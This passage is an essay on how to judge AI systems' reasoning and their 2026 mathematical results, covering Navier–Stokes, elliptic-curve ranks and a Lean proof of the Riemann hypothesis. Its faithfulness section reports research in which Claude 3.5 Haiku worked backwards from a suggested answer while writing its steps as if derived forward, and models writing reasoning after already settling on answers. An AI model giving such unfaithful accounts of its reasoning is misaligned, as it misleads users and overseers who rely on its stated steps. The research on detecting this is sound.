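A judge who has only the written trace can check whether its steps are valid, and a valid derivation shows that the answer is right. The judge can also find mistakes and repeated failures, but can't tell whether the model relied on the written steps or what it left out. If the judge can also run the model, they can change a step and see whether the answer changes, as Nadgir and colleagues did. This tests faithfulness without examining the model's internal activity.

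Records of actions are more reliable than records of thoughts, because the actions really happened. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, had two models from that year play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. With eight disks, the models often returned to an earlier position, and about 40 per cent of the time they repeated what they had done there. The moves show that these models weren't using their earlier failures to choose better moves, whatever reasons they wrote down. The researchers ran each model only once per puzzle, and newer models may do better.

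Internal activity alone can reveal candidates that the model never writes down, as it did with the rhymes. A tool that Anthropic introduced in July 2026 looks for unwritten concepts more generally. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how the model's internal activity tends to affect later output. But a concept can be present without being used, so a judge also needs to change the activity and check whether the output changes. Failing to find a candidate is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the tools detect only part of the model's activity.

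A judge can compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity at the time. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using probes, which are small programs trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions of fact, the probes could identify the answer long before another model could from the text, so the model wrote much of its reasoning after reaching its answer. Stopping the model once the probe's prediction reached high confidence cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent with similar accuracy. On hard science questions the cut was at most 30 per cent, which suggests that more of that writing contributed to the answer.

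Boppana and colleagues also looked at places where a model wrote that it had made a mistake or suddenly seen the answer. These phrases appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's expected answer. This is good evidence that such phrases, which Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss as imitations of human writing, often go with a real change of mind. It doesn't show that the change happened at that exact point in the text or that the writing caused it.

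Comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal activity can also reveal that it worked backwards from an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying a difficult cosine by 5, and told it that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, as if it had worked out the cosine first. The researchers could see from its internal activity that it had used the suggested 4 and the multiplication by 5 still to come to arrive at 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the model changed its value for the cosine to fit.

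## Applying the tests to AI proofs of 2026

Anthropic's researchers caught Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards by comparing its written reasoning with its internal activity. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for the company's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Outsiders have a written proof, a version in the formal language Lean, and OpenAI's short account of how its agents found the result. These materials are enough to answer some of the judge's five questions.

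### The problem and the effort

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, then

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are its causes: differences in the pressure *p*, friction inside the fluid, and any outside force *f*. Friction, whose strength depends on the viscosity ν, tends to smooth out the motion. For about ninety years, mathematicians didn't know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

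The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that a flow can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches long and thin, and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

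OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set a new internal model to work on all six still open and on some easier problems. One of the easier problems was the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. When the agents showed that solutions to those equations can blow up even without an outside force, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the Euler problem.

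| Stage | Who did the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents | About 50 hours |
| Blowup for Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents at once, in the successful group | About 88 hours from the first launch |
| Formal version in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |

### What the agents tried

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for all the problems together. More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the six prize problems. Tao's imaginary team leader, who quietly withdraws a team that does badly, would have left this out. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it, because solving one problem out of six is weaker evidence of ability than solving the only one attempted.

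These figures measure output rather than the number of attempts. OpenAI doesn't say how many groups or approaches there were, so nobody else can calculate a pass@*k*. The formula wouldn't apply anyway, because the agents shared results and OpenAI switched them partway through to a version of the model with more training. The cost gives a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

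A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different sequences of twenty tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. The agents' entire output on Navier–Stokes contains at most 130 billion of these, or about one in 10⁸⁹, which is 295 bits on the measure used for Cleo. So the agents were certainly not printing strings until Lean accepted one. This is a very weak test, though, because fluent nonsense would also pass it.

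The equation suggests a more useful way to describe the space. Take any incompressible motion that blows up, put it into the equation, and rearrange:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − ν∇²*u*.

This is the force that would produce the motion. Candidates are therefore easy to write down, and the test is whether the force stays smooth as the speed becomes infinite. Usually the force becomes infinite too. OpenAI describes the hard part as finding a motion in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that a smooth force remains. A solver could adjust one motion after another until the terms cancelled, or work out what shape the motion must have for them to cancel. Either method could lead to the same proof, and the token count doesn't show how much the agents used each one.

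The search was exhaustive one level up, in the choice of which statements to prove. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, which covers every possibility with little effort because there are only two directions to try. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a readable but still incomplete proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. If the proof holds up, the agents working on version A were trying to prove something false.

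### Where the ideas came from

The model had learned from published mathematics, and its agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. The available literature included a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) explained in a post on the social network Mastodon. The method adds small, very fine ripples to a flow. The flow amplifies them exponentially until they dominate, and then the method adds still finer ones. Infinitely many rounds in a finite time produce a blowup. The method had previously needed a force that was not completely smooth. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a version, developed with a lot of help from AI, that works with a smooth force for the Euler equations.

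A proof can owe something to earlier work even if it uses different methods. OpenAI states that its proofs differ significantly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, and a single stretching vortex doesn't sound much like layers of ripples. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made building a blowup with an outside force look promising, and a solver who knows that has less reason to spend time on A and B.

Buckmaster suspects a more direct influence. Scientific American quotes him as saying that OpenAI's prompt went out "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. If a prompt or a training example contained the central idea, the agents only had to carry it out, much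 as Ben might have taken his trick from a textbook. OpenAI says it offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts. Publishing them would let everyone else check whether a prompt contained the idea, but not whether a training example did.

People also steered the search. Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The mathematicians chose the problems, included Euler as an easier related problem, decided that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising, and gave the agents the Euler solution to build on. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that at least two of the problems were within reach.

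The Euler result is the best evidence that the agents had good ideas of their own. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, and their result differs from the one Alpöge and Buckmaster had at the time. A generator that finds such a result with so little search is well informed. The larger search then started from a solved neighbouring problem, so its 10,000 agents had much less left to find than one might expect from their number.

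### What happened to the failures

OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof worked from such prompts, so it could build on other groups' partial results.

It is less clear whether the agents learned anything from failed attempts. If one group had shown that friction always stops a certain kind of vortex, and Codex had passed this on, thousands of agents could have skipped every vortex of that kind, as a SAT program skips assignments ruled out by a learned clause. Even failed work on version A could have helped, because the point where an attempted proof of smoothness breaks down is a good place to look for a blowup. But if Codex passed on only the promising lemmas, the failed attempts contributed nothing. OpenAI's account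 includes no abandoned approaches, so the public evidence fits both possibilities. It does show that OpenAI moved the agents in response to a success, the Euler solution.

A person would need more than 700 years to read 130 billion tokens without a break, so publishing them all wouldn't help much by itself. A sample of the messages might help, because someone could check, for instance, how often agents returned to an idea after another agent in their group had refuted it.

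### What the written proof and the Lean check add

In the written proof, each line gives a reason for the next. This doesn't show that the agents wrote each line *because* of the earlier ones, as Boghossian's taking condition requires. Many agents could have produced thousands of possible lemmas and kept the ones that fitted together.

The Lean version shows that the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics by permitted steps, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about that. It doesn't certify the written argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can fill a gap or take another route, and Lean accepts any valid route to the theorem. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version after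 the search had ended, so that version can't show how the agents found the answer. The written argument might show this, but the Lean version doesn't verify its steps.

A judge would learn more by changing the problem. Mathematicians have known for decades that two-dimensional flows stay smooth, because a vortex in a flat fluid has no third direction in which to stretch. A solver that understood its proof could point to the exact line that fails in two dimensions. Textbooks explain the general reason, so a harder test would be to strengthen the friction term gradually and ask when and why the cancellation stops working.

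On the public evidence, the effort was a very large guided trial. The generator was well informed, people narrowed its task, and the groups built on each other's successes. The effort surely involved inference too, because it is hard to see how anyone could get such a delicate cancellation by adjusting motions without working out what the terms would do. But this argument rests on the difficulty of the problem, and the agents' messages would be much better evidence.

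### Record-rank elliptic curves

A second AI-assisted achievement of 2026 is much closer to plain search. An elliptic curve is an equation such as

*y*² = *x*³ − 2.

One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines of this kind and changing the sign of *y* gives all the solutions in fractions. This curve needs only one starting point, so its *rank* is 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. High ranks are extremely rare, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

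| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| By November 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li; also a team in Sydney |

All the recent records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, when he found a surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, each starting with 17 independent solutions. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that a sieve picks out the curves that seem likely to have a high rank, and the searchers then look for more independent solutions on those. They found 12 more on the 2024 curve, for a total of 29.

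Here the number of tries is fairly well known. Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates in Quanta's *Transformation* that the searchers have tried about 10¹⁹ curves. Three had a rank of at least 32. By that count, this search was far closer to Ana's method than the Navier–Stokes effort was, but it wasn't blind. The rank-32 equation in the University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) has one coefficient with 71 digits and another with 106. There are more than 10¹⁷⁷ equations with coefficients up to that size, so the searchers tried about one in every 10¹⁵⁸. That is about 525 bits, far more than the 295 for Navier–Stokes, which is a good reason not to compare such scores between problems.

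Most of that selectivity comes from the surface. The number theorist Andrej Dujella told Quanta that AI is "a real participant in the search", but that two decades ago a human constructed the geometric object behind the records. Since August, Li has found several other surfaces that work well. Finding them is the most inventive part of the recent work, because a new surface changes the generator, whereas searching another trillion slices only runs the same generator for longer.

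The searchers learn very little from a failed curve. If one slice has no extra solutions, they cross it off and move on. They learn more when a whole surface yields nothing, because that gives them a reason to look for a better surface.

As for reasons, the record comes with a list of independent solutions that anyone can check. The list proves that the rank is at least 32, but it doesn't explain why this curve has so many when its neighbours don't. Epoch AI included rank 30 among its challenge problems in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI system would need a useful new idea to solve it. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude broke the record within days, but speed is weak evidence of a new idea in a search like this.

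The lack of further records is better evidence, because a solver who knew why certain curves have high rank should be able to produce more of them on demand, as Ben can solve his puzzle for any sum. Lewis Combes, one of the Sydney searchers, told Quanta that after rank 31 he half-expected a new record every week, to advertise some unpublished method of producing ever higher ranks, but the record has stopped at 32.

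### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how irregularly the prime numbers are spread and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the proof a day later. Volunteers established that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

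The process differed from the Navier–Stokes effort. *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (Huxiu, 2026) reports Alpöge as saying that he set the direction and Claude proposed the key chain of steps, which uses *theta lifts*, a known way of carrying information between different families of highly symmetric functions. The work took months. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it did not. Alpöge also says, in a statement quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

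The proof's length is a poor guide to how much work it needed. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary.

### Three complaints

Many mathematicians were unhappy with these results. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. After the Riemann proof, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede questioned whether mathematicians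 should want such proofs at all in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

The wider debate mixes three complaints: that the process was brute force, that people don't understand the proof, and that the solver didn't understand it either. Any of these can be true without the others. A program that prints every string might print a short proof that any student could follow. Ramanujan sometimes found a result obvious when nobody else could see it.

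**Brute force.** Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote this in *After Math* and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it solved chess. As a description of method, the comparison fits the elliptic curves best and the Riemann proof worst, since a mathematician guided the work on that proof for months.

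The hardest case to judge is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 372 open problems for which the manuscripts claimed full or partial solutions. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. That average doesn't rule out brute force, because it covers only the successes and leaves out the time spent on everything else. The number of problems attempted also matters, since solving 372 out of 500 would be very different from solving 372 out of 50,000.

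Even when a proof was found by brute-force trial, saying so is a weak criticism of the proof. People also try things that fail, and the number of failures doesn't make the theorem less true or the argument less illuminating. How the proof was found does matter to someone who wants to know what the solver can do next.

The medallists' complaint is that **people don't understand the product**, and it is the strongest of the three. De Toffoli and Duede say that a proof traditionally gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it. Mathematicians often do trust each other's results, but in principle they can go through the proof themselves. That requires an argument that people can grasp and pass on, and nobody can do this with 17 million lines of code. Friedman believes results checked in Lean, but he agrees that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority".

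One reply is that the argument depends on an unusual definition of proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, begins with David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements that are either axioms or follow from earlier ones, which makes no reference to a reader. This reply settles little, since De Toffoli and Duede already accept that formal proofs exist and can say that mathematicians want something more.

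A better reply is that the Riemann proof was checked more reliably than it would have been by two or three referees. Dozens of people compiled the code, and programs written by different people in different languages checked the result. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on a long public process to catch them. So the complaint should be about the explanation the Riemann proof so far lacks, not about certainty. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value for our knowledge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leading advocate of Lean, said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

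The explanation of a proof may come after the proof itself. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists three results from the same day in order of how "digested" they are, from a readable proof about the Euler equations to the Riemann proof. Alpöge worked on all three with a great deal of help from AI, so AI assistance doesn't by itself make a proof unreadable. The Riemann proof also seems to contain ideas that someone could extract. According to Torres, an early look suggested that it draws on much of modern number theory, whereas the proof about Pythagorean triples may have little to extract beyond failed cases.

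But there may not be enough people willing to digest the proofs. On 3 September, two days before OpenAI's agents found their proof, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. A famous open problem attracts people who invent methods to solve it, and they have less reason to try once the answer is out. DeMillo and Lipton add that human attention is limited. In their view, a theorem becomes part of mathematics when people have read it, criticised it and used it, and this is less likely to happen to any one manuscript when hundreds of dense ones appear at once.

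Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, defends formal work in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that people come to understand mathematics better by putting it into Lean, and that the code they write expresses that understanding. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Lean and understanding are opposed, but it is less reassuring about the Riemann proof, because no person has gone through most of the steps. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky hopes that mathematicians can learn from research on how programmers understand unfamiliar code. Programmers maintain systems that nobody has read in full, but they usually want to know what a part does, while a mathematician wants to know why the theorem holds.

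That people can't follow a proof doesn't show whether its author could. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means being able to "make it fit in your brain" and then rebuild it from its central idea. For example, he could reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without a calculator, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. Philosophers disagree about the details. Boston Review mentions one account on which understanding a proof means reconstructing its underlying plan, and another on which it means being able to reason successfully with it. A judge can test an AI system on either account without deciding whether the system has experiences.

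For the Riemann proof, the evidence is mixed. If Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts before the details existed, it had something like a plan, and the finished code shows the plan worked. But Alpöge thinks most of the proof is unnecessary. Someone who could regenerate the proof from its central idea would know what to leave out, so at the time of the release neither Alpöge nor Claude seems to have understood the whole proof in Buzzard's sense.

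With Navier–Stokes, it isn't obvious who the solver was. The 10,000 agents each produced about 13 million tokens, and perhaps none of them saw the whole argument. To apply Buzzard's standard, OpenAI could give a single agent one paragraph about the stretching vortex, with no access to the published proof, and ask it to rebuild the rest. It would have to use the September version of the model, because newer ones may have seen the proof in training and could reproduce it from memory.
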